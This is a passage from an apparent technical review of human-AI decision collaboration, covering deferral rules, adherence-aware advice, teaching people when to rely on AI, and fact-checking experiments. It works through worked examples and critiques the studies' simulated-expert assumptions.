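Suppose a doctor is confident that a patient does not have heart disease, but the AI predicts that he does, with q at 0.8. Based on her past behaviour, there is a 15 per cent chance that she would accept the AI's answer. The left-hand side is 0.15 · 0.6 = 0.09, which is below an α of 0.1, so the AI withholds its advice even though such advice is right four times in five. If she had a 50 per cent chance of accepting, the left-hand side would be 0.30, and the AI would show its advice.

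Among 100 such patients, 80 have heart disease, and the doctor misses all of them. If the AI showed its advice, she would correctly diagnose 12 of them and wrongly diagnose 3 healthy patients, a net gain of 9 correct decisions. But the rule counts 100 disagreements as equal to 10 wrong decisions, so the AI withholds the advice and all 80 remain undiagnosed. A hospital could reasonably reject this trade-off between doctors' time and missed disease, and at an α of 0.05 the AI would show the advice. At any α above zero, the rule tends to withhold advice most often from overconfident experts, who may need it most.

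The rule also assumes that withholding advice doesn't change the doctor's decision. But a doctor who knows that the AI advises her when its prediction differs from hers could take the absence of advice as agreement and become more confident in a wrong diagnosis. Similarly, the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment may have read a deferral as "nothing found".

### Results from simulated experts

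All the results for TeamRules and REV-AI come from simulated experts working through public datasets. In the 2022 tests, Wolczynski and colleagues simulated three kinds of people. "Rational" people accept advice exactly when they are inaccurate themselves, "irrational" people accept it exactly when they are accurate, and "neutral" people are mostly but not always rational. The table gives the share of wrong final decisions on loan applications when disagreements carry no penalty.

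| Simulated person | Alone (%) | Always advised (%) | Advised by TeamRules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 22.9 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| Neutral | 22.9 | 24.1 | 21.1 |
| Irrational | 22.0 | 41.2 | 22.0 |

The always-advised column uses rules trained only for accuracy. For people who know their own weaknesses, constant advice was slightly better than selective advice. TeamRules had its clearest advantage with irrational people, whom it did not advise. With neutral people, probably the most realistic of the three, it prevented fewer than two errors per hundred decisions. These figures assume the system can predict exactly when each person will accept advice.

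In the REV-AI tests, the simulated experts decided whether to accept advice based on their own confidence and the AI's, as in Wang and colleagues' model, and the system had to estimate this behaviour from data. One test imitated an expert who diagnosed heart disease correctly in 90 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women, but was 97.5 per cent confident about every patient. Most of the patients were men, but 65 per cent of the system's advice concerned women. The expert was nearly twice as likely to accept the system's advice on women as advice on women from an ordinary AI trained for accuracy. A version of the system without the acceptance model also gave highly accurate advice on women, but the expert accepted that advice less often because its predictions were less confident.

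In another test, a missed case of heart disease counted three times as much as a false alarm. The simulated expert often missed the disease in younger patients, and the system's advice reduced the weighted total of errors. But 17.6 per cent more decisions were wrong than without advice, because the advice led the expert to diagnose many healthy people. That trade-off is reasonable if the weighting is right, since a diagnosis is then worth making whenever the chance of disease is above one in four.

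The displayed confidence in that test is harder to defend. When the system's advice contradicted the expert, the average displayed confidence was 86.5 per cent, but the advice was right only 35.1 per cent of the time. The displayed number is the rule's accuracy over all the training cases it covers, whereas the expert needs to know how often the rule is right when she disagrees with it. Suppose a rule predicts heart disease for 100 patients, and 87 of them have it. A good doctor, unaided, diagnoses 80 of those 87 and clears 12 of the 13 healthy patients. She disagrees with the rule about the 7 sick patients she missed and the 12 healthy ones she cleared, so the rule is right in 7 of 19 disagreements, or 37 per cent.

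This is the overlap problem from the chest X-rays, since the rule mostly repeats what the doctor already knows. REV-AI's decision to advise has the same gap, because it estimates the truth from the patient's data without using the doctor's first answer. In the heart disease example above, q was the chance that the AI was right given that the doctor disagreed. If 80 per cent is instead the AI's estimate before it knows her answer, and she is right 85 per cent of the time on evidence of her own, then her disagreement lowers the odds that the AI is right from 4:1 to about 0.7:1, making its answer more likely to be wrong than right.

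Real experts would eventually notice that the system is usually wrong when it contradicts them, but the simulated ones never learn. The simulations also favour the method because they generate behaviour from the kind of model it assumes. Wolczynski and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations may not capture the complexity of real experts. They also tested the system with increasingly wrong estimates of acceptance. The benefit shrank, but the system still mostly avoided making the simulated experts' decisions worse.

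### Advice over a sequence of decisions

A doctor who treats a patient over several weeks makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which she makes the next. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model this as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action leads to a reward and, with some probability, to a new state. The doctor already has a usual policy, and an algorithm recommends another. At each step she follows the recommendation with probability θ, called the adherence level, and otherwise does what she usually does:

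what she does = θ · (recommended policy) + (1 − θ) · (usual policy)

Most algorithms that recommend treatment assume that θ, the probability that the decision maker follows a recommendation, is 1. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead look for the recommendation that gives the best result at the actual θ.

Suppose a doctor can begin with a standard treatment, worth 60 points of benefit, or with a strong drug. The strong drug is worth 100 if she continues it in the second week and nothing if she stops early. Her usual policy is to begin with the standard treatment and, whenever a patient is on the strong drug, to stop it early because of side effects. The best decisions are to start the strong drug and continue it. If the algorithm recommends this, the average benefit is

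θ · θ · 100 + (1 − θ) · 60

because she must follow the advice twice for the drug to work.

| Adherence θ | Recommend the strong drug | Recommend the standard treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 76 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 60 |

If θ is below 0.6, the algorithm should recommend the standard treatment, even though the strong drug would be better if the doctor followed every recommendation. When θ is 0.5, recommending the decisions that would be best if always followed leaves patients worse off than giving the doctor no algorithm.

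High adherence does not remove the danger. If stopping the strong drug early carried a penalty of 1,000 points, the average benefit of recommending the drug would be −3 even at a θ of 0.9. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that rare deviations can make the result arbitrarily worse than both the algorithm's policy and the usual one. They also show that the best recommendation changes only at certain values of θ, such as 0.6 in the example, so a hospital needs to know only which range its doctors' θ falls in.

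If there is only one decision and θ is the same for all advice, the best decision is also the best advice. This can change if people accept some recommendations more readily than others. Suppose one drug is worth 10 points more than the doctor's usual choice and another is worth 6 points more than that choice, but she accepts the first 30 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent of the time. Recommending the first gains 3 points on average and recommending the second gains 4.8.

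In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), a person who receives advice follows it with probability θ, which depends on both the situation and the advice, and otherwise does something different. The machine can also defer, leaving the person to act as usual. Deferring can be the best choice even when the machine has identified the right move. If a player would make the right move 95 per cent of the time without advice, but follows advice 90 per cent of the time, advising her to make that move lowers the chance that she makes it to 90 per cent.

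Real people probably behave differently, since someone about to make the right move would rarely abandon it because an adviser recommended it. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, a player who ignores the advice makes the move she would have made anyway, so the chance of the right move would rise to 99.5 per cent.

The other reason to defer is that constant advice is annoying. Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty β from the reward for each piece of advice. They prove that the machine then advises only when following its best plan from that point gains at least β more than giving no further advice. In another version, the person sets a limit, such as three pieces of advice per game.

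The machine can also learn the adherence level while it advises. Its initial estimate is that the person always follows advice, and it lowers the estimate as the person rejects advice. This works because higher adherence never reduces the best result the person and machine can achieve together, so an overestimate of adherence gives an upper limit on that result.

Chen and colleagues tested their algorithms on a version of the game *Flappy Bird*, in which a player steers a bird past walls to collect stars. The players were two simple programs, one that chased stars and one that avoided walls. When β was 0.3 and a star was worth 1, the machine mostly gave no advice to the program that chased stars where there were few walls, or to the one that avoided walls where there were few stars. This is evidence that the algorithms find where a player is weak, but the test included no human players.

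Both sequential models also keep θ fixed however often the machine gives advice. Noti and Chen's participants gave advice more weight when it was rare, so a machine that learned θ while advising constantly would probably underestimate how readily people would follow occasional advice.

### Teaching people when to rely on the AI

A person can also learn where an AI is weak and decide for herself when to rely on it. Mozannar and colleagues designed a short training course to teach this. They assume a person starts with some rule of thumb, such as relying on the AI when she is unsure. After studying an example, she applies its lesson to similar cases and uses the rule of thumb elsewhere. An algorithm picks the examples one at a time, always adding the one that would most reduce such a person's errors. If she never applies a lesson to cases it doesn't fit, the chosen examples reduce errors by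 at least 63 per cent as much as the best possible set of the same size would.

For each example, the learner answers a question and then sees the right answer, the AI's answer and advice on whether to rely on the AI. The learner then sees two contrasting examples, which show where the lesson applies, and writes the lesson down.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the course with 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who answered questions about short passages of text. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty people took the course, which had nine examples, and then answered 15 questions. They could answer each one themselves or press a button to let the AI answer, without seeing its answer first. Another fifty had no teaching but saw the AI's answer. The remaining fifty took a simpler course without the contrasting examples.

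Overall, teaching people did no better than showing them the AI's answers. On a 0-to-100 scale of how closely an answer's words match the correct one, people who took the course scored 58.2, people who saw the AI's answers scored 57.6, and the AI alone scored 46.7. The course helped people choose which questions to answer themselves. On those questions they scored 67.6, compared with 57.6 for people who weren't taught. But when they handed a question to the AI, the answer scored 50.7, compared with 57.8 for people who weren't taught, so they relied on it too often when it was wrong.

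Half of those who took the course wrote down accurate lessons, such as that the AI was good at questions about one topic and bad at another. They scored 62.8, while the other half scored 53.5. This gap could overstate how much the lessons helped, because people who wrote accurate lessons may have read more carefully. Even the people who wrote accurate lessons often failed to follow them.

Teaching people about real AI systems may be harder. The researchers first analysed the errors of a leading question-answering model and found only a few small areas where it was weak, so they simulated an AI with obvious weaknesses. A course also becomes outdated when the AI changes, as players' knowledge did in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game.

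Teaching still has practical advantages over a personal adviser. The hospital can use the same AI for every expert, and an expert can adapt when she has information about the patient that the AI lacks. But choosing good examples requires knowing where she makes mistakes. In simulations, people who took a 30-example course ended 6.4 points short of an ideal choice between themselves and the AI. When the examples were chosen without information about their errors, the shortfall was 13.5 points, not much better than the 16.7 points with no course.

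### The cost of a first judgement

Noti and Chen's policy and TeamRules both need the person's own answer to every case before they can decide whether to advise, and TeamRules also needs a confidence rating. An expert therefore has to read every case, which rules out the largest saving that AI offers. REV-AI's reconciliation cost does not include this work. The loss compares advising with staying silent after the expert has already answered, so the effort of that first answer is the same either way and cancels out.

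The extra burden is smaller where experts already make their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. Wolczynski and colleagues mention ClearRead Xray, which advises radiologists after they have made an initial interpretation. The only additional work for these radiologists is to record that interpretation and how confident they are in it.

The practice cases add another cost, and many are needed because a model of acceptance learns only from disagreements. If an expert and the AI disagree on one case in ten, collecting 200 disagreements takes 2,000 cases. At Agarwal and colleagues' figure of about $10 per reading, that is $20,000 for each expert, and the developers might have to repeat the collection after an update to the AI. Wolczynski and colleagues expect the long-term gains to outweigh such costs in high-stakes work, but recommend checking this on a small scale first.

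A system could instead predict the expert's first answer, as Tejeda and colleagues did. But a prediction from past cases cannot include what the expert has just noticed about this patient, and that information is the main reason to ask her.

Recording experts' first answers also lets a hospital keep measuring *a* and *c* while the system is running. In Noti and Chen's experiment, however, people who always saw the algorithm's estimates began to give first estimates that resembled them. First answers collected alongside an AI come from experts who have already learned from it, so fitting a deferral rule to them as if they were unaided judgement could lead to wrong predictions of how those experts would read without the AI.

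## Choosing the expert and the advice together

Advisers such as REV-AI always leave the final decision to the same person, and an ordinary deferral rule chooses who decides but not what that person sees. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Yannis Montreuil of the National University of Singapore and his co-authors show how to train software that chooses both the expert and the advice the expert sees.

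An expert here is anything that answers a case, so the AI can be one of the experts. Each expert can receive one of several kinds of advice, or none. The software picks an expert j and a kind of advice k before it sees what the advice says, and it pays a fee for each:

cost(j, k) = loss from expert j's answer given advice k + fee for expert j + fee for advice k

Write r(x) for the expert the software picks and q(x, j) for the advice that expert j would get. The loss is

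L(r, q) = E[ sum over all pairs of cost(j, k) · 1{r(x) = j and q(x, j) = k} ]

Only the pair that the software picks counts. If no advice is on offer, this is the standard deferral loss with fees.

The best rule finds the advice with the lowest expected cost for each expert, counting "no advice" as an option, and then picks the expert with the lowest of these costs. Advice is worth buying for an expert only if it reduces her expected loss by more than its fee.

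This changes who should answer. Take the two experts from the breast screening examples, whose errors are independent of the AI's.

| Expert | Wrong alone (%) | Wrong after seeing the AI's prediction (%) | AI alone wrong (%) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses advice well | 35 | 19.3 | 30 | Expert, prediction shown |
| Uses advice badly | 25 | 33.2 | 30 | Expert, prediction hidden |

An ordinary deferral rule gives the first expert's cases to the AI, because she does worse than the AI when unaided. The new rule gives them to her and shows her the prediction, if her time and the display cost less than about 11 errors per hundred cases would. The new rule hides the prediction from the second expert. Agarwal and colleagues made the same comparison for one AI and the average radiologist in their assignment policy.

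### Why multiplying two losses fails

Developers can't train software directly on this loss because its 0-or-1 terms jump instead of changing gradually, so they use a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. Because there are two decisions, one might multiply a smooth loss for picking the expert by a smooth loss for picking the advice.

Suppose that expert 1 costs 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and that expert 2 costs 0.20 either way. The right choice is expert 1 without advice. In one version of the product, the software gives each expert an advice score s, where a positive score means "show the advice", and training picks s to minimise

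(cost without advice) · e^(−s) + (cost with advice) · e^s

The smallest value of this is 2 · √(cost without · cost with), which is 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2. The part of the loss that picks the expert favours the smaller value, so it selects expert 2, which has twice the cost of the right choice.

The advice score for expert 1 settles at about −1.1, which correctly means no advice. But e^(−1.1) is about a third, so the loss still includes a third of 0.90 for advice that the software would never show. More data would not help, because the example already uses the exact costs. In this example, the software makes the mistake whenever expert 1's cost with advice is above 0.40. With human experts, it would tend to pass over people who perform excellently alone but are easily misled by advice.

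Montreuil and his co-authors prove that the usual logistic version fails in the same way. Giving every pair of expert and advice its own score avoids the problem. With three experts, four kinds of advice and the option of no advice, that means 15 scores.

### A reference expert

Scoring every pair of expert and advice requires data on each pair, and buying all the advice for every training case may be too expensive. If developers instead buy a kind of advice for each case with probability one half, they can count the cases that have it twice. The resulting estimate is right on average, but it rises or falls with the number of cases that happened to get the advice, even if the expert's error never varies.

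The proposed method reduces this noise by using one expert without advice as a reference. Developers know whether the reference was right on every training case. For every other pair, the software learns two error rates, one for cases where the reference is right and one for cases where it is wrong. Suppose a pair errs with probability 0.1 when the reference is right and 0.6 when it is wrong, and the reference is wrong with probability 0.2. The pair's overall error is then

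0.8 · 0.1 + 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.2

The software adds the fees and picks the cheapest pair. The calculation doesn't assume that the experts' errors are independent.

If the reference is a radiologist working alone and the pair is the same radiologist with the AI's prediction, the two error rates reflect how she changes her answers after seeing it. In the earlier example of 100 X-rays, she was right on 80 alone. With the prediction, she was wrong on 3.3 of those 80 (4 per cent) and 12.5 of the other 20 (62.5 per cent), so her overall error was about 16 per cent. The 4 per cent rate depends on *a* and the 62.5 per cent rate on *c*.

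The benefit depends on how well the reference predicts the pair's error. In a simulation where that error was 0.1 or 0.9 depending on the reference, and a quarter of the cases had advice, the method's estimates had 47.5 per cent less variance than a plain average over the cases with advice. There was no gain when the reference did not help predict the error.

### Results with models as experts

In both of the paper's main experiments, the experts are models, not people. In the first, two Qwen3 language models and a smaller text classifier classify claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The advice is a set of retrieved passages. In the second, called Sensitive, three standard prediction models check payment records for fraud, and the advice is extra customer data, such as contact or device details.

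The table gives the average error plus fees, so lower is better. The advice fees are in the same units as the error, so a fee of 0.02 equals two errors per hundred cases.

| Task and advice fees | Chooses expert only | One score per pair | Reference method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, free | 0.627 | 0.563 | 0.555 |
| FEVER, 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.627 | 0.584 | 0.576 |
| FEVER, 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.627 | 0.627 | 0.619 |
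| Sensitive, free | 0.273 | 0.248 | 0.244 |
| Sensitive, 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.273 | 0.258 | 0.253 |
| Sensitive, 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.273 | 0.271 | 0.266 |

Most of the gain comes from being able to choose advice at all, and the reference method adds less than a point. In the last row, the reference method bought no advice but still beat the method that chooses only the expert, so part of its advantage on Sensitive does not come from advice. That part may partly reflect how the researchers chose the final models. On Sensitive, they picked a separate version of the reference method for each fee, using the same cases on which they report results, but they used a single version of the expert-only method for all fees.

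They also compared ways to spend a budget of 8,000 advice purchases on Sensitive. Buying all four kinds of advice for 2,000 payments gave a loss of 0.263, and buying one kind for each of 8,000 payments gave 0.256. Spreading the purchases over more payments gave the reference method more known labels and more answers made without advice. Those answers are easy to collect when the experts are models, but a radiologist would have to read four times as many X-rays to provide them.

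### A person cannot unsee a prediction

The training method assumes that every record contains each expert's answer without advice, and that developers can also get that expert's answer with whatever advice they acquire. A model can process the same case 15 times, starting afresh each time, but a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction can't give the answer she would have given without it. That missing answer is called a counterfactual, and every case in hospital records lacks one.

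The best rule needs only the expert's average error with and without the prediction, on cases that look alike to the software. It doesn't need her to answer the same case both ways, though having both answers makes the estimates more precise.

Asking the expert for her answer before showing her the prediction, and again afterwards, gives her answers both without and with advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared this with showing the AI's findings from the start, using 19 veterinary radiologists, and found that asking for a provisional decision did not lengthen the task. Because the expert has already committed to an answer, her second answer may differ from the one she would have given if she had seen the prediction from the start. In Tejeda and colleagues' data, the two orders gave similar accuracy. However, the method can test only one kind of advice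 per case, because she would already have seen the first kind when shown a second.

The expert can also read the case again after a washout period, as in Agarwal and colleagues' second design. This allows any number of displays, but each one requires another reading.

A hospital can also randomise, case by case, whether to show the prediction. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk assessment's recommendation for a random subset of bail hearings. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases when it was hidden and 75.5 per cent when it was shown, but was wrong about equally often in both groups.

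The trial had a second missing counterfactual, since nobody knows whether a person who had to post cash bail would have complied if released without it. The judge's error rate is therefore unknown in both groups, but researchers can still measure the difference between the two rates. Randomisation makes the share of people who would have complied the same in both groups, so that share cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other.

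Random display needs many more readings than asking the expert to answer every case both with and without the AI. Suppose a radiologist is right on 80 per cent of X-rays alone and 84 per cent with the AI, and switches answers at the rates in the earlier example. To measure the difference with a standard error of one point, she would need about 2,100 readings if she answers both ways on every X-ray, and about 5,900 if the display is random.

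The reference method could reduce that number somewhat if the AI itself were the reference, a change that the paper does not try. The AI's answer is already available for every case. The software would learn how often the radiologist errs when the AI is right and when it is wrong, separately for readings with and without the prediction. The proof that partly observed advice gives the right result on average should still apply if developers also weight her unaided readings to make up for the missing ones. Beginners in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment erred 20 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, with an AI that is wrong on 30 per cent of cases and shown on half of them, the variance of the estimated error would fall by only about 16 per cent.

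Ordinary records can't replace a trial if the radiologist decides when to open the AI's prediction. She will probably open it on cases she finds difficult for reasons that aren't in the software's data, and this will make the prediction look less helpful than it is.

Even a well-run trial measures how people respond to the trial's own pattern of advice. Noti and Chen's participants copied the algorithm's estimate far more often when they saw it only sometimes, so a radiologist who sees the prediction on a random half of cases may respond differently once software shows it on a chosen tenth. The new framework lets the expert's answer depend on the advice for the current case, but not on how often or why she gets advice. Randomising people rather than cases keeps each person in one condition. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) did this with 25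 hiring decisions per person. People did better with an algorithm designed to supply what they lacked than with one designed to make the best hiring decisions itself.

### When the expert's accuracy changes

People's accuracy also changes over time. To account for this, Mou and colleagues designed a rule that uses both the expert's position in a sequence of cases and her results on deferred cases.

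The time-aware rule was 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than an ordinary one in an image-sorting test with simulated experts, whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators. When the researchers replayed 200 real answers from each annotator, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance. On chest X-rays, the average AUC rose from 0.792 to 0.836, but the radiologist was simulated, and the researchers had exaggerated the radiologist's weekly fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

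Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of fatigue. Without feedback on whether the expert was right, the rule lost at most 0.36 points on the image test. Feedback mattered more when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but even with a 15-point drop it added only 0.58 points for one annotator. A hospital that started showing predictions therefore could not count on such a rule to adjust quickly.

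The rule also can't respond to lower accuracy except by deferring less. For the expert in the table who uses advice badly, it would estimate her accuracy at 66.8 per cent and give her cases to the AI, which is right on 70 per cent. Hiding the prediction from her would raise accuracy to 75 per cent. To detect this, the software would have to track her accuracy separately with the prediction shown and hidden, and keep using both displays, because it gets no new data on a display it has stopped using. Mou and colleagues suggest occasional extra deferrals for a similar reason, since a system that rarely defers can't detect that the expert has recovered.

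### Asking the expert without showing her the prediction

The counterfactual doesn't matter if the expert never sees the AI's prediction. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) proposes *Learning to Ask*, in which the software can ask an expert for information and then makes the final prediction itself. It has one model that uses only the case and an enriched model that also uses the expert's answer.

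Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely conditions. The AI's data narrow the possibilities to two, and the doctor's conversation with the patient narrows them to a different two, with one condition in common. The AI and the doctor are each right half the time on their own. No deferral rule can do better than that, because it only chooses between them, whereas a model with both pieces of information is always right.

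With a limit on how many cases can go to the expert, the best rule is to consult her on those where the enriched model is expected to reduce the loss most. Developers can train both models on unaided judgements, which many hospitals already have. The software also combines the expert's judgement with the AI's prediction, so it can learn from data how far their evidence overlaps. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study ignored this overlap.

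The evidence for a gain with real experts is limited. Pugnana and colleagues used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three physicians, and simulated the expert from their answers. When the expert said only whether the patient was healthy, Learning to Ask did no better than learning to defer. When the expert gave a probability for each of four conditions, Learning to Ask was up to about 5 points more accurate, with 90 per cent of cases going to the expert. But those probabilities were the shares of physicians who reported each condition, so some of the gain may come from pooling several doctors' opinions. The software also makes the final decision, and Mozannar and colleagues note that law or accountability may forbid this.

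Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, study software that learns to correct an expert's answers while it is in use. Their example is a weather model that tracks changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Its raw forecasts may not be worth buying, but they become useful once the software has learned to subtract the bias. Because its early corrections are poor, the software might stop buying forecasts before it has learned how useful they could be. The proposed algorithm allows for this by estimating an expert's value optimistically while that value is still uncertain.

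They explicitly assume that buying an answer does not change it or the outcome, "as when a forecast does not affect the weather". Correcting a weather model's forecasts doesn't change the forecasts it makes. But a radiologist who noticed that the software always lowered her estimates might start giving higher ones, and the correction would then be wrong.

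## Fact-checking: choosing what to show from measured responses

Software that picks the expert and the advice together needs data on how people answer with each kind of advice, which is expensive to collect. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) showed how to predict the effect of many displays and deferral rules after measuring people's responses to just one. Unlike in the chest X-ray experiment, the participants were members of the public, who judged whether statements were true or false.

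### One curve in place of a model of the person

They measure V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing an AI's estimate x of the probability that it is true. The estimate has to be calibrated, so that statements shown as 70 per cent likely to be true are true 70 per cent of the time. V(x) already reflects whatever the person does with the number, such as ignoring it or searching less, so the designer can find the best policy without a full model of why people respond as they do. Economists call such a quantity a sufficient statistic.

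If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when x is above one half and "false" otherwise, and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best achievable accuracy at x is therefore

max { V(x), x, 1 − x }

In the experiment, people who saw an estimate of 50 per cent were right 62 per cent of the time, so a person should decide those statements. When the estimate was 81 per cent, people were right 79 per cent of the time, so the AI should decide. A rational person would never do worse than the AI's estimate implies, because she could copy it.

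The designer can also show less than the exact estimate, such as three levels of risk or nothing at all. Whether this helps depends on the shape of V. Suppose the AI's estimate is 50 per cent for half of the statements and 81 per cent for the rest. If people see these numbers, they are right on 62 per cent of the first half and 79 per cent of the second, or 70.5 per cent overall. If they see the average, about 65 per cent, for every statement, they are right on about 67 per cent. When V is convex (curves upwards), showing the exact estimate is at least as good as showing a less precise one. V might not be convex if confident estimates made people stop thinking. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment with recruiters in which a less precise AI led to more accurate decisions.

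The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on x, the estimate shown. People shown 70 per cent must be equally accurate whether the AI estimated 70 per cent for every statement in the group or 50 per cent for half and 90 per cent for the rest. This fails if the person's information overlaps heavily with the AI's. For example, suppose a person knew exactly what the AI knows. If the statements shown at 50 per cent were a mixture of ones the AI was certain were true and ones it was certain were false, she would be right every time, but if the AI's own estimate was 50 per cent for each, she would be guessing. In the experiment the overlap was small, with correlations between people's and the AI's assessments of 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones.

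### Measuring the curve and testing it

In July 2024, the researchers recruited 1,501 Americans on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each of them 30 statements drawn at random from a database of 41,969. Annotators had written the statements from Wikipedia, and 65.4 per cent were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. Participants saw its calibrated estimate and a link to a Google search, gave their own probability on a slider, and then learned the right answer. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification and a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

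To estimate V, the researchers calculated how often people were right at each value of the AI's estimate and smoothed the result. Overall, people were right on 73.5 per cent of statements, almost the same as the 73.3 per cent they would have scored by copying the AI. But they did better than the AI when its estimate was between 33 and 69 per cent, and worse outside that range. The curve was also approximately convex. The best policy was therefore for the AI to decide alone when it was confident, and for people to decide the other cases after seeing its exact estimate.

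In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) fixed the policies for a second experiment before running it. In September 2024, 2,000 new participants each judged eight statements under each of five policies, in random order.

| Policy | Predicted from the first experiment (%) | Measured in the second (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, no estimate shown | 67.3 | 68.9 |
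| People decide everything, estimate shown | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| People decide everything, one of three average estimates shown | 73.2 | 72.5 |
| AI decides confident cases, no estimate shown on the rest | 74.8 | 74.7 |
| AI decides confident cases, estimate shown on the rest | 75.1 | 74.9 |

The AI alone would score 73.3 per cent, so splitting the cases between people and the AI gains about 1.6 points. Showing people the AI's estimate on the cases they decide adds only 0.2 points, which could be chance. V is nearly flat between 33 and 69 per cent, so a person is about as accurate when she sees 45 as when she sees 60. Hiding the estimate also reduces the average time people spend per statement from 20 seconds to about 16, counting the statements the AI decides, partly because the best policy without a display sends people fewer cases.

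These predictions are a demanding test, because nobody in the first experiment had worked without an estimate or with only three levels. The largest error was for people who saw no estimate, who did 1.6 points better than predicted. This is probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people, which breaks the assumption that only x matters. The other clear error, for people who always saw the estimate, comes from a difference between the two groups of participants, not from a failure of the assumption.

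The second experiment also shows how far unaided judgements can mislead a developer about people's accuracy with a display. The three-level display sorted statements into those the AI thought probably false, uncertain and probably true. A developer relying on the judgements of people who saw no estimate would predict accuracies of 61, 64 and 74 per cent for the three groups. With the display, people were right on 73 per cent of the first group and 78 per cent of the last, and V had predicted 73 and 79. Both methods predicted 64 per cent for the uncertain group.

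A deferral rule fitted on the unaided figures would still have made the right choice for each group. The AI was right on 76 per cent of the first group and 81 per cent of the last, well above people's accuracy with or without the display. The unaided estimates were wrong only for cases that the AI should decide anyway. This result depends on the AI's estimate being nearly useless to people when it is close to 50 per cent, and would not hold for an AI that gave people new information on its uncertain cases.

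### Less effort and too much confidence

People worked less when the AI was confident. In the first experiment, they spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was 100 per cent than when it was 50 per cent. In the second, seeing the estimate reduced the average time of about 48 seconds by 3.7 seconds, and the share of statements for which people said they used outside sources fell from 69 to 63 per cent. Most of the reduction was on statements that the AI rated below 25 or above 75 per cent.

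Some of this loss of effort is sensible, since there is less reason to look up a statement that the AI rates as almost certainly true. But people then didn't follow the AI closely enough to benefit from its confidence. The loss of effort itself seems to have done little harm. The researchers calculate how often a person's own information, without the AI's, would have led to the right answer. Showing people the AI's estimate lowered this rate by 2.7 points on statements that the AI rated below 25 per cent, and by 0.1 points overall. The calculation measures effort only by time, clicks on the search link and self-reported use of sources, so it would miss someone who spent as long on a page but read it less carefully.

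The larger problem was overconfidence. In the first experiment, 29 per cent of the statements that people called certainly false were true. In a log-odds model like the one for radiologists, participants gave a weight of 0.8 to the AI's estimate and 1.6 to their own information, while the radiologists gave 0.26 and 0.87 in the 2023 version of the chest X-ray study. Both groups showed automation neglect, the participants mainly because they gave their own information too much weight and the radiologists mainly because they gave the AI too little.

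Suppose true and false statements are equally common. A person judges from their own information that a statement has a 25 per cent chance of being true, and the AI's independent estimate is 80 per cent. Combining the two with Bayes' rule gives a 57 per cent chance that the statement is true.

| AI's estimate (%) | Right answer (%) | With the participants' weights (%) | With the radiologists' weights (%) |
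|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 57 | 34 | 36 |
| 50 | 25 | 15 | 28 |

The two sets of weights lead to almost the same mistake when the AI disagrees. When the AI adds no information, the participants' weights still make the answer too certain.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that participants' accuracy would rise by 1.7 points if only their overconfidence were removed, by 0.1 if only their neglect of the AI were removed, and by 2.2 if they updated perfectly. Training these participants in how often they are wrong should therefore help more than showing them evidence of how good the AI is. The researchers did not preregister this analysis, and it assumes that everyone combines information by the same rule. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may misjudge their own abilities but trust outside advice. That is a reasonable guess, but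 the two experiments also differ in task, AI and statistical method.

### When people receive only the hard cases

Once the AI takes the confident cases, the remaining ones are harder and may contain a different share of true statements. In the policy without a display, 57 per cent of the statements left for people were true, compared with 65.4 per cent in the whole database. Participants saw the 57 per cent figure on screen. Agarwal and colleagues therefore predict accuracy on these statements as V(0.57), or 64 per cent, which matched the result.

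The new expectation also changes which statements the AI should decide. If the estimate is shown, the AI should decide those it rates below 33 or above 69 per cent. If the estimate is not shown, it should decide those below about 40 or above about 68, because a person told only "57 per cent" does worse on statements the AI rates as probably false.

The share changes much more if the AI may take cases on one side only. Suppose a platform lets the AI confirm statements as true but requires a person to judge everything else. The best rule is for the AI to confirm statements it rates above 58 per cent, which removes most of the true ones. In the experiment, people who judged the remaining statements without seeing the AI's estimate were right on 61.2 per cent of them, but they believed that about 65 per cent of the statements they saw were true. V predicts that people who know the real share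 will score 65.3 per cent, because they will be less inclined to answer "true".

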